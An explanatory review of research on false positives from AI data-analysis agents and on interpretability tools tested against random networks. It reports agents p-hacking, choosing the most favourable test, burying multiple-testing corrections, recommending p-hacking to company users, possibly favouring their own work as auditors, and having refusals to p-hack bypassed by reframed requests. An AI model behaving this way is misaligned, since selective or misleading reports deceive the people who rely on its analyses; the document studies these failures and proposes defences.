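| Does a simplified page layout speed up reading with dyslexia? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
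| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Do children's habits of copying others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues say that a "yes" was not well supported for six of the eleven datasets, but this doesn't mean that the agent usually gave a false "yes" for those six. For the five that failed both checks, its average answer on the real data was "no", and we would expect a high overlap if the real table contains no more evidence for a "yes" than the shuffled one. The average was also below 50 for every shuffled table. But at least one of the 100 runs on each real table produced a "yes", so a user who ran the agent once could have got a misleading answer.

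The agent may have missed a real effect when it answered "no" on the monkey data. The researchers who collected that data had concluded that location matters more than group size.

The school dataset failed the overlap check even though its shuffled answers averaged only 17. The overlap came mainly from the real table, where answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20. The agent was therefore responding to something in the data, but its interpretation often differed between runs, possibly because they adjusted for different background variables, such as family income.

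A conclusion can also pass both checks on weak evidence. The yes check measures the agent's average answer for one table, and repeating the analysis adds no data. With enough runs, even a mean of 51 would pass. A relation would pass both checks if it is real in the table but has a different cause from the one in the question, as with the hospital markers on X-rays.

### How often the agent answered "yes" on shuffled data

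The study's appendix gives the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled answers rather than the number above 50, but these figures set an upper limit. By Cantelli's inequality, if a set of values has standard deviation σ, the share lying at least t above the mean cannot exceed

σ² / (σ² + t²).

For the red-card question, the shuffled answers had a mean of 23.2 and a standard deviation of 5.44. An answer counts as "yes" only if it is at least 51, which is 27.8 above the mean, so at most 3.7% of the answers (3 out of 100) could have been "yes". The same calculation gives at most 9 out of 100 for each of seven datasets. The limits are much higher for chimpanzees (21), teeth (31), affairs (46) and copying (51). Over all 1,100 shuffled runs, at most 16% of the answers were "yes", and the true rate could be far lower.

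*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) used shuffled columns in an earlier experiment to measure agents' false-positive rates on hypotheses from published research in six fields. The allowed rate was 10%. A simple code-writing agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 14.5%, and the same design built on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a rate of 24.8%. An agent that alternated between reasoning and running code had a rate of 7.8%. On two sets of biology hypotheses, these agents' rates were between 0% and 2%. The models are now old, but the results show that the rate depends on the task and the agent's design as well as the model.

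### Misread p-values and favourable tests

Rewolinski and colleagues read the explanations for "yes" answers on shuffled data and found two main causes. One was that the agent misunderstood statistical significance. In a shuffled version of the affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of parents had had an affair. The p-value was 0.78, and a second analysis gave 0.87. The agent still wrote that the data provided evidence of an effect, and it answered 80.

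The researchers suggest that the agent took high p-values to mean high significance. It may instead have scored the direction of the difference and largely ignored the p-value. In a shuffled version of the tooth data, it answered 60 when the p-values were 0.08, 0.15 and 0.68. But it noted that some comparisons lacked strong statistical support, so it evidently didn't take all three values as strong evidence.

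The other cause was p-hacking, in which the agent ran several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Five independent tests at the 5% level give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Analyses of the same relation usually overlap, so the chance would normally be between 5% and 23%.

The agent fitted two models to the shuffled data on copying, which came from children at eight sites. It found no effect of age, but one site had a p-value of about 0.006, and the agent answered 70. Each model presumably tested age and seven differences between sites, making sixteen tests in all. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be 1 − 0.994^16, or about 9%.

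The chimpanzee example is less clearly p-hacking. One model gave p-values of 0.012 for sex, 0.308 for age and 0.144 for help, and the agent answered 60. Correcting for three tests lowers the threshold to 0.017, so the result for sex is still significant. It stops being significant only if we also count three tests from a second model, none of which was significant. A careful analyst would occasionally make this mistake too.

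An agent can also get a false positive from a single test if the test doesn't suit the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research in which GPT-5.4 tested whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the proportion of cancer cells in the sample. The agent noticed a few extreme values but used linear regression anyway, and those values produced a highly significant result. A test based on ranks found no significant relation, because replacing each value with its position in the order limits the influence of extreme ones.

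### An open search for interesting patterns

A yes-or-no question limits what an agent can report. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski instead asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code whether a dataset contained any interesting patterns. Kucharski had simulated the data as pure noise, with five demographic and six behavioural variables for 100 imaginary people.

Claude Code reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. It corrected for multiple comparisons only after Kucharski asked whether the finding was robust, given how many things it had compared. It then multiplied the p-value by roughly 25, the number of tests it had run, got 0.475, and withdrew the finding.

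In a new session on the same data, the agent reported that women had about twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. It suggested real-world reasons for the difference and explained why the finding would be useful for designing surveys. It also reported that the relation between screen time and exercise reversed with age and differed between occupations.

Multiple testing explains the education result better than the difference between women and men. Eleven variables form 55 pairs, and the p-value of 0.0001 for women and men is still only 0.0055 after multiplying by 55 to correct for the number of tests. The two sessions also conflict. In the first, Claude Code reported that it had compared all the variables and that education was its strongest finding, but comparing women and men should have given a much stronger one. Either it skipped that comparison, the sessions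 used different tests, or one session's report was wrong. This was a single informal trial, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude Code makes such errors.

### Different answers from the same data

Rewolinski and colleagues also checked how many runs a reliable classification needs. For eight of the eleven datasets, a sample of five to ten runs gave the same classification as all 100 at least 95% of the time. The red-card question took about 15 runs. For the school data, samples agreed with the final classification less than half the time until they included about 50 runs. The mortgage classification settled only at about 100 runs, where the sample is the full set and has to agree with it, so more runs might change the classification.

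Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, studied how agents' results vary on the same data, using 4,946 runs with four models and three datasets. They specified the quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree just by measuring different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, also audited every run and passed 67%. For a question about television news and political views, even the runs that passed gave estimates ranging from negative to positive. The agents chose different background variables, types of regression and ways of combining survey years. Telling some agents to seek support for the hypothesis shifted the results, but p-values on this question varied widely under every set of instructions.

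The audit may have favored Claude Sonnet 4.5. With neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of Sonnet's runs and between 19% and 29% of those by the other three models. Sonnet may have done better analyses, but a model may also judge work less strictly when it resembles its own.

Runs can disagree without any of them being wrong. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same data on trades in a US stock fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed from 2015 to 2024. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variance came from whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. Both measures are legitimate, but a rising share price increases only the dollar volume.

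Reviews by other agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports reduced it substantially, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation, so the agreement is poor evidence that the agents had found the right answer.

Sometimes the cause is missing documentation. In a test described in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents tried to reproduce a published study of survey data. The published text didn't explain, for example, how to treat the income value 999,996, which meant the person hadn't answered. Such gaps changed the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000.

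Human analysts also disagree about the red-card dataset, which comes from a study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the teams' reports on the agent's scale. On those scores, 76% of the reports counted as "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's runs on the real data. With only 29 reports, this difference could easily be chance. The comparison also depends on how the reports are scored, since the original study counted 20 teams (69%) as having found significant evidence of bias. The human reports' scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40.

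### Stated confidence and stability

Having an agent estimate how stable its answer is would take less computation than running the analysis 100 times. Rewolinski and colleagues had a separate copy of the agent read each analysis and its code, without running anything. The copy estimated how many of 100 repeats, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. The researchers compared this estimate with the share of actual runs that scored higher.

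The rank correlation was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, even for answers at the extremes.

The figure for shuffled data is low partly because the answers the reviewer had to predict were mostly close together. On the shuffled monkey data, their standard deviation was only 4.4, so ranking them meant distinguishing an answer of 22 from one of 27. A correlation over all the runs also doesn't measure whether the reviewer recognised the rare false "yes", such as the 80 for the affairs data, which would be more useful to know.

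### Choosing tests before seeing the data

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* proposes a system called POPPER that limits false positives while still allowing several tests. One agent designs each test from the names and descriptions of the columns, without access to the values, so it can't choose a test because the result looks good. Another agent runs the test, and the system converts its p-value into an "e-value", here

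e = 0.5 / √p.

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. For example, p-values of 1 and 0.0088 give e-values of 0.5 and 5.33, whose product is 2.67, so the system continues testing. If the hypothesis is false and the p-values are valid, the product averages at most 1. It can reach 10 no more than 10% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. This limit holds even if the system stops testing as soon as the product reaches 10.

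On shuffled data, POPPER's false-positive rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% on the three sets of hypotheses. Using Fisher's test to combine the p-values gave rates of 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3%. Fisher's test is an older method that doesn't allow for stopping early when the evidence looks strong.

The guarantee depends on the agent calculating valid p-values for relevant tests. POPPER's false-positive rate on one of the biology sets rose from 8.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78% with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku.

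## Data-analysis agents given a belief or a wanted result

Telling an agent that the answer was probably "yes" or "no" made little difference in the experiment by Rewolinski and colleagues. Other researchers gave agents a stronger reason to prefer one answer, such as a political belief or a request for a compelling finding, and sometimes got much larger effects.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

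Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. In the main experiment, the question was how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The data were survey answers collected from about 152,000 people between 1985 and 2016, along with immigration figures for their countries. Prompts described half of the agents as scientists who wanted tougher immigration laws and the other half as scientists who wanted looser ones.

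Each side had 20 agents, all running Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, with its earlier results available. It then chose one of its 100 models to report.

The agents reported how much the share of people supporting welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average effect was 0.020 (2 percentage points) higher among the pro-immigration agents than among the anti-immigration ones. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap was 0.028. Agents given opposing beliefs also reported different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

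Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on welfare attitudes, so the disagreement doesn't show which agents reported a false pattern. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link between the two. A gap of 0.008 remained, 40% of the original.

Chance patterns can produce such a gap. A test at the 5% level has a 2.5% probability of a false positive in any one direction. With 100 independent tests, the probability of at least one in the direction the agent prefers is

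1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

This is equally true for both sides. An agent's 100 models overlap heavily, so the real probability is lower. But the shuffled table also had only about 107 sets of immigration figures, few enough for sizeable relations to appear by chance. The 0.008 is an average difference from one shuffled table, so we can't infer from it how often agents would report a significant effect in such data.

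### How the gap grew

In the first round, the two sides' models gave nearly the same average result. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as the agents tried different kinds of analysis, and widened again when they chose which model to report. Miao and colleagues call these stages exploration and selection. Both added substantially to the gap on all four questions.

The agents' notes show how exploration can go wrong. Two agents with opposite beliefs got similar, slightly negative results from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent accepted the result as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. The adjustment is reasonable, but only the agent whose belief the result contradicted gave it extra scrutiny.

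Adjusting for stable differences between countries probably didn't help the pro-immigration side, because across all the models it made a positive result less likely. The choice of immigration measure mattered far more. Models using the number of immigrants already in a country tended strongly to give negative results, while models using the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents used flows more often. The two measures correspond to somewhat different questions, so both kinds of result could be correct. But a gap between the two sides still appeared when Miao and colleagues fixed the measure and the outcome in advance.

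They conclude that stating a belief is enough to produce the divergence. This conclusion is too strong, because the prompts also told the agent to approach the analysis from that perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. Each round's instructions reminded it of its perspective.

### Why reviewers passed both sides

Before the review, another agent corrected errors in how the reported analyses calculated uncertainty. Codex, running GPT-5.4, then checked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and 137 of the 160 analyses passed (86%). People with doctoral-level statistical training reviewed 40 of them, three to each analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). Neither side's analyses passed the AI review significantly more often than the other's.

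The reviewers received a summary of the final analysis, including its measures, sample and method, but not the other 99 models. They were also instructed not to fail an analysis just because they would have chosen differently. They could therefore catch a badly built model, but couldn't tell whether an agent had picked a well-built model because of its result.

The review may not have been very good at catching bad models either. The AI and the human majority agreed on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. If the AI passed 86% of these 40, they would agree about 70% of the time by chance alone (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22). The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other. So the pass rates show that most of the analyses looked acceptable, but don't establish that they were sound.

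### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for "multiverse value") to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other possible data, while the m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other possible analyses. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with results ≤ t, share of analyses with results ≥ t).

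If 1.5% of the analyses give a result at least as low as the reported one, m is 0.03. If someone picked the reported analysis from the pool at random, m would be below 0.05 only 5% of the time.

The researchers built the pool from about 6,000 models produced by pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents, keeping the 4,392 that passed review. This cost about $100. They compared results by z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. A result is usually considered significant if its z-statistic is beyond about ±1.96. The middle 95% of z-statistics in the pool ran from −5.3 to 2.9.

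They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05, which Miao and colleagues consider evidence of selective reporting. Underestimated standard errors in some human analyses could also explain the low m-values, because they would make the z-statistics too extreme without any selection. The agents' models went through a correction step and a review before joining the pool, but the human analyses didn't. One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2.

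The m-value also depends on which agents are in the pool, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that adding agents with more extreme beliefs can make an extreme claim look ordinary. Suppose 15 of 1,000 analyses are at least as extreme as the claim, so m is 0.03. If 200 analyses from more extreme agents are added, and 60 of them are at least as extreme as the claim, the count becomes 75 of 1,200 and m rises to 0.125, even though the data and the claim are the same.

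A large m-value isn't evidence that an effect is real, although Miao and colleagues classify a result with a small p-value and a large m-value as a "robust signal". If a sample contains a strong chance pattern, nearly every reasonable analysis will find it, so the result will have a small p-value and an unremarkable m-value even though the pattern would vanish in new data. The best analysis can also have a small m-value if most of the analyses in the pool use a poor measure. The m-value is more useful for prompting questions about how someone chose an analysis than for testing whether its result is true.

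### Newer models and the search for significance

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts and corrected data. They reproduced the effect with Sonnet 4.6 but not with two newer models. The last column gives the average z-statistic of the anti-immigration agents minus that of the pro-immigration agents.

| Experiment | Anti-immigration agents reporting a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents reporting a significant positive effect | Difference in z-statistic |
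|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 (Miao and colleagues) | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Gunsilius and colleagues) | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | 0.2 |

(The text by Miao and colleagues gives −5.7 for the first row, but Gunsilius and colleagues read −4.2 from the accompanying figure. Among the human teams, the difference was only −0.6.)

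The newer models still produced false positives when asked for an impressive result. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one compelling finding to motivate the next study. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

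The data had nine outcomes, each measured at two times. Reporting the best of 18 independent tests would give a significant result 60% of the time (1 − 0.95^18), so choosing the best outcome could explain Opus's rate. Luna's 98% requires a wider search, for example through subgroups.

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in their reports, typically counting more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as their main answer. Across the four agents, only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave the corrected value in the opening. A hurried reader could therefore easily miss the information that undermined the findings.

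### Testing for selection by running the agent again

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a way to detect selection. They run the agent's chosen analysis on random parts of the data and sort the parts by whether the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported. They then give these parts to fresh copies of the agent and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so at a rate a₁ on the favourable parts and a₀ on the others, a reported p-value u becomes

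u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

In one test, GPT-6-Luna received a prompt written in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, requesting a compelling finding from the immigration data. The agent reported that immigration reduces support for welfare, with a p-value of 0.0123. It had apparently chosen this result for its statistical significance rather than its fit with the client's politics. It chose the same analysis on 15.8% of the favourable parts and 6.4% of the others, so the corrected p-value is about 0.030. If the two rates were equal, the p-value would stay the same.

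The m-value here was 0.23, not low enough to suggest a problem, because just under 12% of the analyses in a pool from 60 agents had a result at least as negative.

In the simulated job-support trials, the correction reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 further runs of the agent for each finding. In a version of the trials with a true effect on employment, it detected an effect 49.5% of the time with 240 runs per finding, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. The correction also relies on agents being able to tell whether two analyses are the same, and it can't account for a person who keeps rewriting the prompt until they get the answer they want.

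### Hints and explicit pressure

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to pressure in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* According to Miao and colleagues' summary, ordinary framing or a hint about the wanted direction changed the estimates only modestly, while explicit prompting inflated them. The agents could refuse to p-hack, but making the request sound more legitimate got around the refusals.

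In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, a biased framing also had little clear effect on analyses of immigration and welfare. The number of Claude Code runs whose written verdict supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20, and for Codex it rose from 3 to 4. The share of statistical models with a significant positive effect moved in opposite directions for the two agents. The framing might have affected the verdicts more than the estimates, but such small differences could easily be chance.

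The framing also seemed to change how Claude Code worked. For 109 of 193 analytical decisions, it made a particular choice more often in one condition than in the other, and for 24 of them the difference was at least 25 percentage points. However, if an agent makes a choice half the time on average, a difference that large will occur by chance between two sets of 20 runs in about 15% of cases. The changes in Claude Code's decisions were also unrelated to those in Codex's, which suggests that many of them were random variation.

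In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated data on hospital mergers with a known correct answer. They used neutral prompts and prompts that hinted at a wanted result. The models most likely to be right with neutral prompts were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most with the hints. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can think of more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what the user wants.

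This pattern could be partly arithmetic, because a model that is usually wrong has few correct answers to lose. In the simulated job-support trials, by contrast, Opus 5.5 had a lower false-positive rate than the less capable Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6.1-Sol had a lower rate than the less capable GPT-6-Luna. The tasks were different, so these results don't refute Allen and Peterson, but they make a general trade-off between capability and reliability less likely.

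The same model can also behave differently on different tasks. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known dataset on minimum wages. GPT-6-Luna was more likely to choose its original analysis when the p-value was low, but Sonnet 5.5 was not. In one run, Sonnet explicitly declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 results. It sometimes recognised the dataset, but disguising the data barely changed its behaviour. In the simulated trials, however, Sonnet 5.5 reported significant effects 74% of the time.

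### Searching through company experiments

In an A/B test, a company shows a product change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret these tests. In some sessions with users who wanted positive results, the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users also got it to search for a period with a significant result. In a four-week test, a seven-day period can start on any of 22 days, so searching them all means running 22 overlapping tests.

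Meta's agent chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary software calculates the results. This prevents invented figures but not p-hacking, because every number in a selective report can be correct. Meta now audits completed sessions for p-hacking and advises basing launch decisions on measures and durations fixed before the test.

Daley and colleagues show that the problem occurs in real use, but they don't say how often these recommendations occur. Their report also shows that the pressure can come from ordinary users with a stake in the outcome, even when no researcher has assigned the agent a belief.

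### Choosing the model that labels the data

A researcher can also p-hack by using a language model only to label the data. Suppose a study uses a model to label thousands of news articles as hostile or friendly, then tests whether hostility rose after an election. Different models will label some articles differently. Someone who tries six models with three prompts each has 18 sets of labels and can report the one that gives the wanted p-value. This raises the chance of a false positive even though most of the labels will agree.

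Researchers normally guard against p-hacking by preregistering, which means publishing their analysis plan before they have the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this doesn't work well with a language model that is already available, because a researcher can run the analysis first and write the plan afterwards. It proposes committing to a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

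Nobody can try out the labels of an unreleased model, so this should make it harder to choose a model for its results. But the new model would still label the same articles. If those contain a chance pattern that current models already reveal, the new model will probably label them similarly and reproduce it. Preventing that kind of false positive requires new data as well.

### Separating the belief from the search

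The experiment by Miao and colleagues can't show how much of the gap came from the belief and how much from the required search. The belief was already in the prompt in the first round, when the two sides' average results were nearly the same, so by itself it hardly changed the average result of the models that the agents tried first. This fits the modest effects of ordinary framing that Asher and colleagues found. An agent that had to report after one round might still have chosen whichever of its ten models best supported the belief, but the first-round averages don't measure that choice.

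Requiring 100 models is somewhat realistic, because agents sometimes run dozens of models or tests in one analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code fitted an average of about 55 models per run without the biased framing. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests per run.

An agent can also select a result without a long search. When GPT-6-Luna answered the think tank's request, it fitted the same regression for six measures of support for welfare and chose the one with the clearest result. To separate the two causes, researchers could give agents the same belief but let them fit one, ten or 100 models, then repeat the test on many shuffled tables. They would need to test a request for a compelling finding separately, since Luna ignored its assigned belief but still selected for statistical significance.

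## Interpretability tools applied to untrained networks

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network works by examining its weights and internal activity. For example, they may want to know whether a language model has an internal signal for sarcasm, or whether it represents where cities are. They can test their methods by applying them to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any concept it seems to have learned is a false pattern.

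### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of activity across many units. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for these directions:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer. For each token, this gives a list of numbers, x.
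2. They train a small second network to rebuild x from a few features. Its encoder calculates a strength z for every feature, almost always zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds up the results: x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …
3. They collect the passages in which a feature fires most strongly, and another language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. This is the feature's name.
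4. A language model then uses the name to predict where the feature fires in other passages.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for this, describes two ways to do the last step. In "detection", the scoring model judges which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some words in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those words activate the feature. Researchers can report the result as an AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

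### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on training in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B named and scored 100 randomly chosen features.

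One random version used the weights Pythia had before training. Two others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. In a control, the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of every token's embedding, so two occurrences of the same token had unrelated embeddings.

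| Network | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 |
| Weights from before training | 0.88 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.50 |

These figures are for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the study. They come from Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, because Heap and colleagues show the scores as curves. The scores of the individual features they list roughly match the table. Sixteen features from the trained model average 0.85, and five from the noise control average 0.51.

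The naming score also depended little on the autoencoder's quality. For a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, much smaller autoencoders with only four active features reconstructed the model's activity clearly less accurately but got similar naming scores.

### False names or real structure?

Some of the names are wrong. In one random network, a feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, a pattern the passages don't support. But another feature fired on "small", and its name, which mentions adjectives describing size, is roughly right.

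A random network can have a feature for "small" because the word has the same embedding every time it occurs. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂).

An autoencoder can still find the directions after they change because the strengths stay the same. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but the structure remained after those steps in a small simulation by Heap and colleagues.

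The noise control supports this explanation. It kept all the trained weights but removed the link between a word and its embedding, and the score fell to chance. With random embeddings, which preserve that link, the score stayed at 0.87. The random network itself may also contribute. In further simulations, sparse autoencoders could reconstruct structured inputs with much sparser features than they needed for noise, but this difference nearly disappeared after both kinds of input had passed through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

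In either case, the "small" feature describes a real regularity in the text, but it is not evidence that the network learned anything about size.

### The defenders' reply

Several researchers replied to Heap and colleagues in a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They argued that the scoring is at fault, because a feature that fires on a single token is the easiest kind to name. They also pointed out that Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders, from 2023, had already included a network with random weights. That network had many single-token features, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

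Heap and colleagues' printed examples support this reply. For each of the nine features from random versions of the largest model, the strongest activations shown are on a single token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "Christian". Such features are easier to describe than the more abstract ones in the trained network's later layers, which probably also explains why the random networks scored higher. Heap and colleagues themselves say that sparse autoencoders may capture more in trained networks than in random ones.

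To measure the difference, they calculated how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If p is the share of the activity that falls on a given token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random networks.

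High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because features in the noise control fire on many different tokens and have high entropy too. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and a high naming score. For example, a feature in its layer 16, named mainly for death and mourning, had about the same entropy as those in the noise control but a naming score of 0.87.

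The reply is right that trained and random networks contain different features, but this doesn't make the average naming score evidence of what a network has learned.

### Making the autoencoder random instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random. This tests whether the autoencoder's own training matters. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

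- With a frozen decoder, the features' directions are random and fixed, and the autoencoder learns only when each feature fires.
- With a frozen encoder, a random combination of the layer's activity determines what each feature responds to. The autoencoder learns the directions and the threshold for firing.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

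The table gives results for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using an autoencoder with 73,728 features, about 160 of which were active at once. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a property of a text, such as its sentiment or topic, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

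| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the naming test, the fully trained autoencoder reached an accuracy of 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

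No single restricted version matched the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted versions match them is too strong, because it compares the full version with whichever restricted version did best on each measure. In 30 comparisons across models and layers, the fully trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30, and was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The differences are often small, though. In the table, the frozen decoder's margin over guessing on the probing test is 87% of the full version's.

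The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot about the real features, so its good scores don't show that random directions are enough. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a direction at right angles, lowered the editing score only to 0.68. With completely fixed directions, the score was 0.55.

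The frozen encoder does well for a different reason. Its features respond to random mixtures of a trained network's activity, which contains real information about the text. Among 73,728 such mixtures, some will relate to sentiment or topic, and the probing test uses the best one. A high score can therefore reflect what the language model has learned rather than what the autoencoder has.

### A test with known features

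Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

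In an easier version where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK, another type of autoencoder, recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. The directions were therefore recoverable, but an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the data without finding them. TopK had no such advantage on real language models, where restricted versions of it remained competitive with the full one.

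### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They used a standard analysis but deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to be related to the photographs. If a scan has 10,000 locations and each has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, about ten will look active by chance.

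*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical claim. Researchers would state which behaviour they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They would also report their uncertainty and test the result against a suitable alternative, such as what the same method finds in random networks.

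The test works like the label-shuffling test but uses random networks instead of shuffled labels. The p-value is the share of networks, including the trained one, that score at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applies the test to probes trained on a network's internal activity, using 100 random networks each time:

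- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes could identify nouns, verbs and so on from every layer, but only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
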